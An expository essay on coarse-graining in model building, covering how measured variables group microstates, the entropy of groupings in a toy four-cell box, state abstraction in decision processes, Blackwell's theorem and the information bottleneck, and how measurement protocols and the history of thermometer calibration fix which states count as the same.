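# Choosing the measured variables for a model: coarse-graining, measurement protocols and which states count as the same

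## How a measured variable groups states of the world

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a system with a simpler one that treats many different states as the same. Physicists do it when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure rather than the positions and speeds of its molecules. Doctors do it when they sort patients into "fever" and "no fever". Every model with measured variables coarse-grains something, so its builder has to decide which differences between states to keep. Work on that decision comes from statistical physics, where it goes back to the nineteenth century, and from information theory, causal inference and the philosophy of science.

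Take a thermometer on the wall of a room that reads 20 °C. The air around it consists of an enormous number of molecules, each with a position and a velocity. Swap the velocities of two molecules on the far side of the room, or nudge one of them a millimetre to the left, and the reading stays at 20. Flack (2017), in *Coarse-Graining*, calls a description of this kind "lossy but true". Temperature leaves out nearly everything about the individual molecules, but it adds nothing that was not already there in their motion. (Flack describes it as the average speed of the particles. Strictly, it tracks their average kinetic energy.)

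### Microstates, variables and blocks

A microstate is a complete description of a system at the finest level under consideration. For air in a room, that usually means the position and velocity of every molecule, but not the internal state of the nuclei. A variable is a rule that assigns one value to every microstate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) similarly defines a variable as a function on a set of "worlds", with a range made up of the values it can take. One of its examples codes education from 0 to 5, with 5 for any doctorate, including the highest degrees in law and medicine. A surgeon and a historian can therefore both be coded 5, and no later analysis of that column can distinguish them.

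Any variable therefore defines a relation between microstates, in which two microstates are related if they get the same value. This is an equivalence relation, which means it is reflexive (every microstate is related to itself), symmetric (if a is related to b, then b is related to a) and transitive (if a is related to b and b to c, then a is related to c). Transitivity is the property that people break by accident, for example by counting states as the same when they are too close for a thermometer to separate. The thermometer may be unable to separate 20.0° from 20.1°, or 20.1° from 20.2°, but still be able to separate 20.0° from 20.2°. Counting states as the same when they have the same number in the logbook preserves transitivity.

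Shalizi and Moore prove in *What Is a Macrostate?* that an equivalence relation divides the microstates into non-overlapping sets that together include every microstate, and that any such division defines an equivalence relation. The division is called a grouping, or partition, and each set in it is a block, which physicists call a macrostate. Real readings fluctuate, so strictly speaking, one microstate corresponds to a spread of possible readings. Shalizi and Moore treat observations as exact, and so does the example below.

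The names of the values make no difference to the grouping. Celsius and Fahrenheit give the same blocks, since each converts into the other without loss. (Round both to whole degrees and this stops being true, because the two scales then cut in different places.)

### A box with four cells

Real gases have too many microstates to list, so we use a toy model of a box with four cells in a row, each either hot or cold. HHCC is the state in which the first two cells are hot and the last two are cold. The box has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 microstates, which we assume are equally likely. An instrument shows only the number of hot cells.

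| Hot cells | Microstates in the block | Probability | Bits the reading supplies | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4/16 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6/16 | 1.42 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 4/16 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 4 | 0 |

The count produces five blocks, of sizes 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. The same 16 microstates can be grouped in other ways, ranging from a separate block for each microstate to a single block holding all 16, which an instrument stuck on one value would produce. Grouping A is finer than grouping B, and B is coarser than A, if every block of A lies inside a block of B.

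Many groupings lie between the two extremes. Sixteen objects can be divided into blocks in 10,480,142,147 ways, but hardly any of these would interest anyone. One of them, for example, merges CCCC with HCHC and leaves every other microstate alone. In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, Palessandro (2026) points out that a computer could in principle list every grouping of finitely many microstates, but that no procedure could do so for infinitely many. The paper also notes that an arbitrary grouping does not in general correspond to a physically meaningful variable. Palessandro's candidates for what makes a grouping worth considering include the available instruments and what a given prediction or control task requires.

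### How much information a reading supplies

The last two columns of the table use Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon. It measures how uncertain the value of a variable is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Shalizi and Moore describe entropy as the smallest number of yes-or-no distinctions needed, on average, to specify a variable's value. The box's entropy is 4 bits, because log₂ 16 = 4, and one question per cell ("is it hot?") identifies the microstate.

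Now read the instrument. A reading of 0 leaves one microstate out of 16, so it supplies all 4 bits. A reading of 2 leaves six. Six equally likely possibilities carry log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of uncertainty, so this reading has supplied only 1.42. Weighting each reading by its probability gives the average:

(2 × 1/16 × 4) + (2 × 4/16 × 2) + (6/16 × 1.42) ≈ 2.03 bits.

The same average over the last column gives 1.97 bits still missing, and the two amounts add up to 4 bits. *Thermoinformational State Construction* (2026) gives the general rule as H(X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y), where X is the microstate and Y is the block it falls in. The uncertainty about the microstate is the uncertainty about the block plus the average uncertainty that remains inside the block.

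The count has less entropy than the microstate (2.03 bits against 4), although coarse-graining is often said to increase entropy. As *Thermoinformational State Construction* explains, many statements of that kind refer to a different quantity, which adds in the uncertainty within blocks. The classic version comes from the physicist J. Willard Gibbs. His procedure, which Robertson (2018) describes in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, divides the space of microstates into small cells and spreads the probability in each cell evenly across it. Suppose an observer knows for certain that the box is in HHCC. The microstate and the count, which is 2, then both have zero entropy. Gibbs's smoothing gives each of the six microstates with two hot cells a probability of 1/6, which raises the entropy to 2.58 bits. The box has not changed, but the observer has discarded the knowledge of which of the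 six microstates it is in. Physicists do this because the unsmoothed entropy of an isolated gas stays constant, while the smoothed entropy can grow, as the entropy of thermodynamics does. Gibbs compared it to a drop of ink in water. Under a microscope the ink keeps its volume and stretches into ever thinner threads, but to the naked eye the whole glass turns pale blue.

Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, traces the link between entropy and "missing information" to an observation Ludwig Boltzmann made in 1894, before information theory existed. Missing information here means the alternatives that remain after someone has recorded everything observable on the large scale. *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles* (2025) still uses this idea in observational entropy, which is defined by dividing the state space into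 macrostates that each correspond to a possible observation.

The figure of 2.03 bits depends on the probabilities as well as on the grouping. Suppose heat moved between the cells so fast that all four were always hot together or cold together, with even odds. The count would still group the microstates into the same five blocks, but three of them would never occur. There would be one bit of uncertainty about the microstate, and the count would resolve all of it.

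Real measurements usually recover far less than half the detail of a system's state. Shalizi and Moore calculate the entropies for a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, where internal energy is the only large-scale quantity that can still fluctuate. The entropy of the internal energy is 33.3 bits, compared with about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits for the microstate.

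### Adding a second variable

If we divide the box down the middle and count the hot cells on each side separately, each count can be 0, 1 or 2. Two microstates are in the same block only if they have the same left count and the same right count. Palessandro calls this the common refinement of the groupings by left count and by right count. Its blocks are the non-empty overlaps between a block of one grouping and a block of the other.

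For the box, this gives 3 × 3 = 9 blocks. Four contain one microstate, four contain two, and the block with one hot cell on each side contains four. The entropy is now (4 × 1/16 × 4) + (4 × 2/16 × 3) + (4/16 × 2) = 3 bits, so knowing both counts leaves, on average, only one bit of information about the microstate unknown.

The new grouping is finer than the one from the total. It splits the old block of six states with two hot cells into three blocks, which are HHCC, CCHH and the four states with one hot cell on each side. Hydrodynamics is finer than thermodynamics in the same way. Thermodynamics describes a fluid by bulk totals and averages, while hydrodynamics uses local densities, and Shalizi and Moore note that many hydrodynamic macrostates correspond to each thermodynamic one.

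Some pairs of groupings can't be ordered this way. The left count merges HHCC with HHHH, which the total keeps apart, and the total merges HHCC with CCHH, which the left count keeps apart, so neither is finer than the other. Entropy does rank them (1.5 bits for the left count, 2.03 for the total), but the left count still carries information that the total lacks.

### The same blocks from different variables

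Suppose a second observer records the total number of hot cells and the difference, left minus right. Each entry below is one block.

| | Right count 0 | Right count 1 | Right count 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left count 0 | total 0, difference 0 | total 1, difference −1 | total 2, difference −2 |
| Left count 1 | total 1, difference 1 | total 2, difference 0 | total 3, difference −1 |
| Left count 2 | total 2, difference 2 | total 3, difference 1 | total 4, difference 0 |

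No pair of total and difference appears twice, so the second observer has the same nine blocks and the same 3 bits as the first. Either observer can work out the other's numbers: left count = (total + difference) / 2, and right count = (total − difference) / 2. Shalizi and Moore point out that for an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, pressure and volume give the same macrostates as temperature and entropy. Similarly, Spirtes notes in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that anything one can say with a person's height and weight, one can also say with height plus weight and height minus weight.

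The choice between such pairs is a matter of taste for sorting microstates but not for other purposes, and the box already shows two reasons why.

The choice of variables can change whether they are statistically independent. The left and right counts are independent, but the total and the difference are not, because a total of 4 means the difference must be 0, and an odd total means the difference is odd too. The total and the difference each supply 2.03 bits alone but only 3 bits together, so they share about 1.06 bits. Spirtes gets a stronger effect from two particles whose positions are independent, each with a variance of 1. If the particles are described instead by "twice the first position plus the second" and "the first plus twice the second", these new variables each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8. Neither new variable causes the other,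 and no hidden third factor drives both, but a researcher who had only these variables might spend a long time looking for such a factor.

The other reason concerns intervention. If one cell on each side is hot and the remaining cold cell on the left is then heated, only one of the first observer's variables changes, the left count, which goes from 1 to 2. Both of the second observer's variables change, the total from 2 to 3 and the difference from 0 to 1. Raising the total while holding the difference at 0 requires heating a cell on each side, which changes both of the first observer's variables and can only take the total from 2 to 4. Changing one variable while leaving the other alone is therefore a different physical operation for each observer, even though the blocks are identical. Spirtes finds the same two-way pattern with the particles. This matters for studying causes because, as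 Woodward (2015) observes in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, many methods of causal inference reach different conclusions about the same system depending on the variables they start from. Woodward assumes that some choices are better than others, but whether any are privileged in nature is a separate dispute.

An observer who has only the total can get the nine blocks by also measuring the left count, the right count or the difference. Each adds the same 0.97 bits to what the total supplied. Shalizi and Moore show that, in general, all the variables that could complete a given grouping carry the same amount of new information. They leave the choice among these variables to practical matters, such as which one an experimenter can measure.

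### Three reasons for treating states as the same

So far "the same" has meant only "in the same block". People put states in one block for different reasons, and it is easy to confuse these reasons.

Sometimes the instrument cannot distinguish two states. The counter on the lid shows 2 for both HHCC and CCHH, and only a better instrument could tell them apart. Robertson finds that physicists most often justify coarse-graining by the imprecision of measurement, and argues that this justification is poor. It invites the complaint that the irreversible behaviour of gases is an illusion, or a fact about human beings and their imprecise instruments.

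Robertson's alternative is abstraction: leaving out detail because it is irrelevant, whether or not anyone could measure it. If the target is the total heat that the box will give up to a tank of water, HHCC and CCHH are the same even to an observer with a perfect thermometer in every cell. Some of the coarse-grainings that Robertson describes fit this reading much better than the first. One of them keeps the probabilities for where a single particle is and how it moves, but drops all the correlations between particles, which a blurred instrument would be unlikely to do. But whether a detail is irrelevant always depends on the target. If the target is whether the seal on the left-hand wall will melt, the difference between HHCC and CCHH matters very much. The counter on the lid still can't distinguish them, so an observer who assumed that any difference it misses is irrelevant would risk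 a wrong prediction about the seal.

Sometimes a description counts two states as different when there is no physical difference between them. Suppose someone says the two hot cells in HHCC hold "heat A" and "heat B", and counts A-then-B and B-then-A as two states. There are 12 ways to place two labelled heats in four cells but only 6 arrangements of hot and cold, so the extra bit of entropy (log₂ 12 against log₂ 6) comes entirely from the labels. The same problem arises with molecules. In thermodynamics, entropy rises when two different gases mix but does not change when a gas mixes with more of itself. A count that gives every molecule its own identity yields a rise in both cases, which is one form of the Gibbs paradox. *The Gibbs Paradox Revisited* (2010) reports the usual repair, which is to divide the number of states by N!, the number of ways to order N molecules, because swapping two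 molecules of the same gas has no physical effect and leads to no new state. Physicists disagree about whether this needs quantum mechanics. Saunders (2018), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, holds that it also works in classical physics, and that it amounts to no longer using a particle's place in a list as a label for it.

Only this last kind of merger loses no real detail, and data alone may not be enough to identify it. Shalizi and Moore give the example of nematic liquid crystals, whose rod-shaped molecules line up along a common direction but look the same when turned end over end. An experimenter who did not know this, and recorded the direction as an arrow, would find that which way the arrow pointed was random, and could merge opposite arrows without losing predictive power. But a real difference with no bearing on the target would give the same result. For the liquid crystal, the known symmetry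 of the molecules establishes that opposite arrows describe the same state.

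## Stating the purpose and the detail it needs

The melting seal example showed that nobody can judge a grouping without knowing the target. The builder also has to choose how far ahead the model must predict (the time horizon) and how large an error is acceptable (the tolerance).

Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, complain that earlier researchers who studied how to choose variables never asked what the variables were for. Some, for example, accept a grouping if the future block depends only on the present block, not on earlier ones, but a variable that always equals 7 meets that standard. Others accept a grouping if knowing the microstate would not help predict the future block, a standard that pure noise meets. Both standards are versions of closure, a useful property, but neither variable would help predict anything else.

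Wolpert and colleagues start instead from the quantity the scientist wants to predict, a measure of how bad each error would be, and a set of weights for how much each future moment matters. One of their examples is a flock of birds. The microstate is the position and velocity of every bird, which comes to 6,000 numbers for a flock of 1,000. If the target is the flock's centre of mass, they suggest that 15 numbers may be enough: three for the centre's position, three for the flock's total momentum and nine for an ellipsoid fitted to its shape. Those 15 numbers would be of very little use for predicting which birds will collide.

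### States that give the same predictions

Palessandro has a recipe for turning a target and a horizon into a grouping. Let h be the observable that the builder wants to predict. Start the system in microstate ω, run it for H steps, and write down the value of h at the start and after every step:

$$\Psi_H(\omega) = \big(h(\omega^{(0)}),\, h(\omega^{(1)}),\, \ldots,\, h(\omega^{(H)})\big).$$

Two microstates go in the same block if they produce the same list.

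Suppose a three-bit register displays only its first bit. At each step, the first bit moves to the end and the other two move one place to the left. Starting from 110, the register changes to 101 and then 011, so the display reads 1, 1, 0.

| Horizon | Blocks | Number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {000, 001, 010, 011}, {100, 101, 110, 111} | 2 |
| 1 | {000, 001}, {010, 011}, {100, 101}, {110, 111} | 4 |
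| 2 | each microstate alone | 8 |

Horizon 0 covers only the present reading (Palessandro's own definition starts at one step). At horizon 1 the builder needs the first two bits, and at horizon 2 all three. Longer horizons require no more bits, because the register returns to its starting state after three steps.

Palessandro points out that a grouping built this way keeps exactly the distinctions the prediction needs. Any description that merges two microstates that produce different lists will get at least one of the lists wrong, and separating microstates that produce the same list doesn't improve the prediction.

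Predicting further ahead doesn't always take more detail, though. If the purpose is to predict only the display two steps from now, the third bit is enough, which makes two blocks. Eight blocks are needed when the model must also predict the display correctly at every step up to then.

Tolerance for error can change the grouping just as much. Suppose the builder has to predict all three displays but can accept one mistake. Two blocks are then enough. One contains the four microstates with mostly 0s and has the forecast 0, 0, 0, and the other contains the four with mostly 1s and has the forecast 1, 1, 1. One block would be too few, since any single forecast is wrong at least twice for half of the microstates. Merging states that are "close enough" would not work, because closeness is not transitive here, as with the thermometer. 000 and 001 differ in one place, and so do 001 and 011, but 000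 and 011 differ in two. The builder can avoid this problem by choosing one forecast per block and checking every state in the block against it.

A purpose also includes the conditions in which the model has to work. Wolpert and colleagues describe a cylinder with a gas on each side of a sliding partition. Both gases start at known temperatures and pressures, and the partition then slides slowly at a known rate. Its position is the only variable needed to predict both temperatures and both pressures, because the formula that converts position into temperature already includes the starting values. If the starting temperatures varied from day to day, position alone would not be enough.

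### Merging states for a decision

Many models are built to guide a choice, which may need less detail than a forecast. Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards) usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. The value of an action is the total reward the decision-maker can expect after taking it, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy assigns an action to every state.

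*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the ways of merging states into five levels. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises the levels and what each one guarantees.

| What the merged states share | Does planning still find the best policy? | Does Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method? |
|---|---|---|
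| Dynamics and rewards | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though its value estimates may never settle |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

The last row is there because merging two states with the same best action can still lead to a worse choice at an earlier state. Consider a courier who can drive to town A, paying a toll of 1, or to town B for free. In either town the best action is to deliver the parcel, which pays 10 in A and 2 in B. Grouping by best action merges the towns, so the model assigns a delivery in either one the same average of 10 and 2. The planner therefore takes the free road and earns 2 instead of 9. The merged model still gives the right action once the courier has arrived, but it hides the difference in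 pay needed to choose the road. Grouping by the best action *and its value* keeps the towns separate.

Walsh and colleagues give an example with four variables: horizontal position, vertical position, a colour and a counter. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1, but the penalty for raising the colour grows with the colour's current value. The planner must keep the colour to preserve the values of all actions, even though the colour affects only the penalty for an action that is never the best one. The two position variables are enough to preserve the best action and its value. If the colour and the counter can each take 100 values, each position has 10,000 states in the full description, 100 if the planner keeps position and colour, and one if it keeps only position. Grouping states only by their best action would also drop the vertical position, and planning then goes wrong.

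Two tasks can need different groupings of states even when the system and rewards are the same. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) covers estimating how well one policy would do from data gathered under another. Its conditions for merging states differ from those for learning a policy, and one of its conditions comes from running the decision process backwards in time.

All five levels require exact equality, which is rare in practice. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, note that exact merging can't simplify a problem in which no two situations are exactly alike. They study four kinds of merging that require only near-equality, and bound how much worse the resulting decisions can be for each.

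### When more detail can't hurt

Suppose that measurement uses no resources and that the decision-maker reasons perfectly and knows all the probabilities. Then a finer grouping is at least as good as a coarser one for every decision. If neither of two groupings is finer than the other, each is better for some decision. This is the form Blackwell's theorem takes for groupings when the payoff can depend on any detail of the microstate.

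The first half is easy to prove. Anyone with the finer reading can work out the coarser one from it and act on that, so the finer reading allows every strategy that the coarser one does.

For the second half, suppose that grouping A is not finer than grouping B. Then A merges some pair of microstates, x and y, that B separates. Suppose also that an observer wins a prize of 1 for correctly naming the microstate when it is x or y, and nothing otherwise. An observer with B can win in both cases, but an observer with A gets the same reading for x and y, so must give the same answer and can win in only one. If B is not finer than A either, there is another pair for which the observer with A has the advantage.

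The total and the left count in the four-cell box are two such groupings. With all 16 microstates equally likely and a prize of 1 for a correct answer, the average winnings are:

| The prize is for naming | Observer reads the total | Observer reads the left count | Observer reads both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the total | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| the left count | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |

The total has the higher entropy, and it is still the worse reading for anyone who is worried about the left-hand seal.

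Blackwell's own version also covers noisy instruments. Instrument B is a "garbling" of instrument A if someone could reproduce B's readings by adding noise to A's, without looking at the system again. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) states the theorem that A is at least as good as B for every payoff and every set of probabilities if and only if B is a garbling of A. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved that a garbling is never better, but could prove the converse only for a choice between two hypotheses. He gave the general result in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), crediting Sherman and Stein with an earlier proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes.

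The theorem covers all decisions, but a model built for a particular target doesn't need to serve all of them. If payoffs depend only on the total, reading the total is at least as good as reading the left count for every such decision, although neither grouping is finer than the other. Green and Stokey (1978), in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons*, make the general point that when payoffs depend on a separate unknown quantity, a finer grouping is always at least as informative about it, but a more informative grouping need not be finer.

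It's also easy to confuse a finer grouping with an instrument that responds to finer differences. An example from Rauh and colleagues, retold here as a medical story, shows why the distinction matters. Of a doctor's patients, 3/8 are healthy, 3/8 have illness A and 1/4 have illness B. The doctor scores 1 for giving an ill patient the right treatment, and healthy patients don't affect the score. The first test is positive for everyone with B, two thirds of those with A and none of the healthy. The second is positive for everyone with B and one third of everyone else, so it doesn't distinguish patients with A from healthy ones. The doctor's best average score is 3/8 with the first test and 1/2 with the second.

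The first test is good at picking out healthy patients, which has no value here, and it gives A the same result as B two times in three. The second does so only one time in three. Rauh and colleagues prove that this kind of blurring never increases the number of bits of information a test carries about the patient's condition, so the better test here is not the one with more bits. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which is about merging the readings after the test, whereas here the merging comes before the noise.

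### What detail costs

People who build models have to pay for measurements, and their computers and data are limited. A thermometer in every cell costs more than one counter on the lid. Wolpert and colleagues count the effort of the initial measurement once and add the computation needed to run the model forward at each step. The number of variables is only a rough guide to the amount of computation. They note that a slightly larger model in which each variable affects few others may run faster than a smaller one in which every variable affects all the others.

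In work on planning first published in 1994, Boutilier and Dearden adjust the level of detail to the time available. A coarse description produces a usable plan quickly, but a better plan needs a finer description and more time. A planner with an hour should therefore group states into different blocks from a planner with one second.

Extra detail also causes a less obvious problem when data is limited. Suppose we record the box for 1,000 steps to learn how it changes over time, and use the recording to fill in a transition table, which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current one. A table for k states has k rows of k probabilities. Each row must add up to 1, so the table has k(k − 1) free parameters.

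| Description of the box | States | Free parameters | Observed steps per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of hot cells | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Left count and right count | 9 | 72 | about 14 |
| Full microstate | 16 | 240 | about 4 |

If the box spends equal time in all 16 microstates, it visits each about 62 times. A typical entry in the full table is 1/16, or about 0.06. With 62 visits, its standard error is about 0.03, half the entry itself. The block with two hot cells gets about 375 visits, so an entry of 0.2 in its row would have a standard error of about 0.02.

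(Blackwell's theorem survives this, because it assumes that the decision-maker already knows the probabilities.)

The number of free parameters depends on what the builder already knows as well as on the number of blocks. If the builder knows from physics that the cells heat and cool independently, and at the same rates in every cell, the full 16-state model has only two free parameters, and 1,000 steps are plenty. Without any such knowledge, fitting a detailed model takes much more data.

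*Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) gives a procedure for choosing among candidate groupings. A coarse grouping distorts the system, while a fine one leaves too little data for each estimate. The algorithm uses statistical tests to balance these two errors, and its guarantee holds for a finite amount of data, given some assumptions about the candidates. Where recording takes little effort, it makes sense to record the finer variables anyway and merge them when fitting the model, because separate counts can't be recovered from their total.

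### Putting a price on detail

Wolpert and colleagues combine these considerations into one quantity for the builder to minimise. Their model has three parts. A map π turns the microstate into a starting value of the chosen variables, a rule φ moves those variables forward in time, and a map ρ turns them into a prediction of the target. The objective is

$$K(\pi,\phi,\rho) = \kappa\,\mathscr{C}(\pi,\phi,\rho) + \alpha\,\mathscr{E}(\pi,\phi,\rho),$$

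where 𝒞 is the cost of measurement and computation, and ℰ is the average prediction error, with each future moment weighted by its importance. The constants κ and α set the exchange rate between the two.

For example, suppose all eight microstates of the rotating register are equally likely. Let ℰ be the expected number of wrong predictions among the three displays, and let 𝒞 be the number of bits the model stores.

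| What the model stores | 𝒞 | ℰ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.5 |
| The first bit | 1 | 1 |
| Whether most bits are 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The first two bits | 2 | 0.5 |
| All three bits | 3 | 0 |

With κ = 1, the best of these models stores nothing if α, the penalty for a wrong prediction, is below 4/3. The best model stores the majority bit if α is between 4/3 and 8/3, and all three bits if α is above 8/3. Storing the first two bits is never best, though Palessandro's recipe selects exactly those bits at horizon 1.

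The answer changes if the cost depends on how many bits are read rather than stored. Finding the majority requires reading all three bits, so the majority bit now has a cost of 3 and is never worth having. The builder should read everything if α is above 2 and nothing if it is below. Wolpert and colleagues deliberately let the choice of costs depend on the problem. They also mention alternatives, such as minimising the error within a fixed limit on minutes or dollars.

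In many problems, nobody knows how to score errors. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) gives speech as an example. Writing down the "correct" penalty for each distortion of a sound wave is practically impossible, but it may be easy to name another variable that the sound should predict. If that variable is the transcript, the speaker's identity matters only as far as it helps recover the words, and the reverse is true if the variable is the speaker's identity.

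Let X be the detailed state, Y the target and X̃ the compressed description. The method chooses X̃ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = I(\tilde X; X) - \beta\, I(\tilde X; Y),$$

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that two variables share. The first term is the detail that X̃ keeps about the state, and the second rewards whatever part of it bears on the target. At β = 0 everything goes into a single block, and as β grows the description can become more and more detailed.

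Tishby and colleagues allow "soft" groupings, in which a state can belong to several blocks with different probabilities. (If each state must go wholly into one block, the first term is just the entropy of the grouping.) The best assignment satisfies

$$p(\tilde x \mid x) \propto p(\tilde x)\, \exp\!\big(-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid \tilde x)\,]\big).$$

Here D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the block's forecast of Y is from the forecast based on the state itself. States therefore tend to share a block when they lead to similar forecasts of Y, however different they are otherwise.

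For the box, let the target be the total number of hot cells. When β is below 1, the penalty for each bit of detail exceeds its benefit, so a single block is best. Above 1, the best grouping has five blocks, one for each possible total, and increasing β further never justifies splitting them. Most targets depend on the state less neatly, so the best grouping becomes more detailed gradually as β increases.

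The method needs the joint probabilities of X and Y, which the builder may have to estimate from the same limited data as before. It also ignores the stakes, so one bit about a melting seal would count the same as one bit about a harmless flicker. Wolpert and colleagues also warn about using mutual information to score a model's predictions over time. Suppose a system stays at 0 or 1 forever, while its model flips between 0 and 1 at every step. The two share the maximum information at every step, but no single rule for reading the model's output is right on both even and odd steps.

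### When nobody can list the variables in advance

All of these methods assume that the builder can find out which variables the target depends on. Palessandro proves that for some infinite systems this is impossible in general, even when their laws are completely known. The motivation comes from biology. Stuart Kauffman and collaborators have argued that evolution keeps creating new functions and niches, so nobody can say in advance which variables a future description of life will need.

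The system in the proof is an endless row of bits, g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on. The observable is g₀, and the other bits are hidden and never change. At each step a separate mechanism, which Palessandro calls the context, can copy one of the hidden bits into g₀. If it copies g₂, g₅ and then g₂ again over the next three steps, a builder with a three-step horizon needs only g₀, g₂ and g₅.

If the mechanism picks bits 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, the needed variables keep changing, but it is clear that every bit will eventually be picked. Now suppose the mechanism is a computer that runs every program in a numbered list of all programs, giving each program its own number as input. It interleaves their steps so that no program waits forever. When it finds that program n has halted, it picks bit n once. At all other steps it sets g₀ to zero.

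Bit n will therefore matter at some point if, and only if, program n halts on input n. An algorithm that could decide, for every n, whether bit n will ever matter would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. If a bit is going to matter, running the system for long enough will reveal it, but in general no amount of waiting can establish that a bit never will. For any particular date and horizon, though, a computer can work out exactly which bits the builder needs.

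Finite systems are an exception. A mechanism with finitely many states and fixed rules must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats the same loop. The builder can therefore get a complete list of the variables it picks by following it until the first repetition. Palessandro adds that this search may still take too long in practice. A mechanism with only 100 bits of memory can go through 2¹⁰⁰ states before repeating, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

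## Writing the measurement protocol

Suppose a model's variables include the day's average temperature outside a building. The way that average is calculated affects which days are grouped together. One common method averages the highest and lowest readings, and another averages 24 hourly readings. If 23 of the hourly readings are 10 °C and one is 20 °C, the first method gives 15 °C and the second gives 10.4 °C. Both methods give 15 °C for a day that stays at 15 °C throughout. The first method therefore puts these two days in the same block, while the second separates them by more than four degrees.

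To fix the grouping, the builder has to write a measurement protocol, the full procedure that turns a system into a recorded value.

### From a room to a number

Most thermometers work by contact. A platinum thermometer, for example, contains a thin wire whose electrical resistance rises as it gets warmer. It measures the temperature of the wire, so a protocol for measuring air temperature has to bring the wire to the same temperature as the air. Direct sunlight would heat the wire above that temperature, which is why weather stations keep their thermometers in shaded, ventilated boxes.

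An infrared thermometer measures radiation instead. Air emits very little at the wavelengths these instruments use, so one pointed across a room measures the far wall. The reading also depends on an assumption about how well the wall emits. Plaster emits well, but polished metal emits poorly and mostly reflects radiation from its surroundings. Two rooms with equally warm air but different walls can be in the same block for the contact thermometer and in different blocks for the infrared one.

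The protocol also sets the volume and the time that a reading covers. One small sensor measures only the air around it, while with the average of ten sensors, rooms that differ only in where the warm air is count as the same. If a heater makes the room's temperature swing between 19 °C and 21 °C every ten minutes, a single reading depends on when someone takes it, but a ten-minute average is the same at every point in the cycle. Sensors also do some averaging, because they warm up and cool down gradually. A sensor that takes a minute to register most of a sudden change will barely respond to a five-second draught.

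Next comes calibration, which compares the instrument with known temperatures. Suppose the thermometer shows 0.3 in melting ice, which is at 0 °C, and 30.1 in melting gallium, which is at 29.76 °C. If the error changes steadily between these two fixed points, the corrected temperature is

$$T = (\text{reading} - 0.3)\times\frac{29.76}{30.1-0.3}.$$

A reading of 20.4 becomes 20.07, and a log kept in whole degrees shows 20.

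This correction, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the blocks until someone rounds. An uncorrected reading of 20.6 goes into the log as 21, but the corrected value, 20.27, goes in as 20. A correction that uses a second measurement, such as the strength of the sunlight on the sensor, can change the blocks even before rounding.

In *Calibration* (2017), the philosopher Eran Tal distinguishes an instrument's indication from the measurement outcome. If a thermometer in a room displays 20.4, that number is the indication. The outcome is a claim about the room's temperature, which the experimenter infers from the indication using a model of how the thermometer works. Two laboratories that model the same thermometer differently can therefore report different temperatures from the same indication.

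### Checking a scale without a standard

The calibration above assumed that the melting temperature of gallium was already known. The first people to build thermometers had no known reference temperatures. *Inventing Temperature* (Hasok Chang, 2004) describes how they managed without them.

Even the fixed points needed a protocol. An eighteenth-century thermometer by the instrument maker George Adams marks two boiling points for water: 204 °F, where it begins to boil, and 212 °F, where it boils "vehemently". The boiling temperature also depends on air pressure, the vessel and how much air the water contains. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc removed the air from some water and heated it to about 112 °C before it boiled. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended putting the thermometer in the steam, because the steam's temperature was much steadier than the water's.

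The temperatures between the fixed points were harder to measure. Makers marked 0 and 100 on the tube and divided the space evenly, but liquids don't all expand in the same way. Chang reproduces a comparison from 1836 in which a mercury thermometer reads 50 when an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, you would have to plot each liquid's volume against the true temperature, which you can measure only with an already validated thermometer.

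De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees, which he thought should give water at 50. Mercury thermometers came closest to that reading. But the test works only if water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and nobody could check that without a trusted temperature scale.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault relied on a weaker assumption, that a body has only one temperature at a time. If so, thermometers of the same type should agree with each other. Above 300 °C, mercury thermometers could differ by several degrees because different kinds of glass expand differently. Air thermometers continued to agree even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities. That was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, although it didn't prove that their readings were correct.

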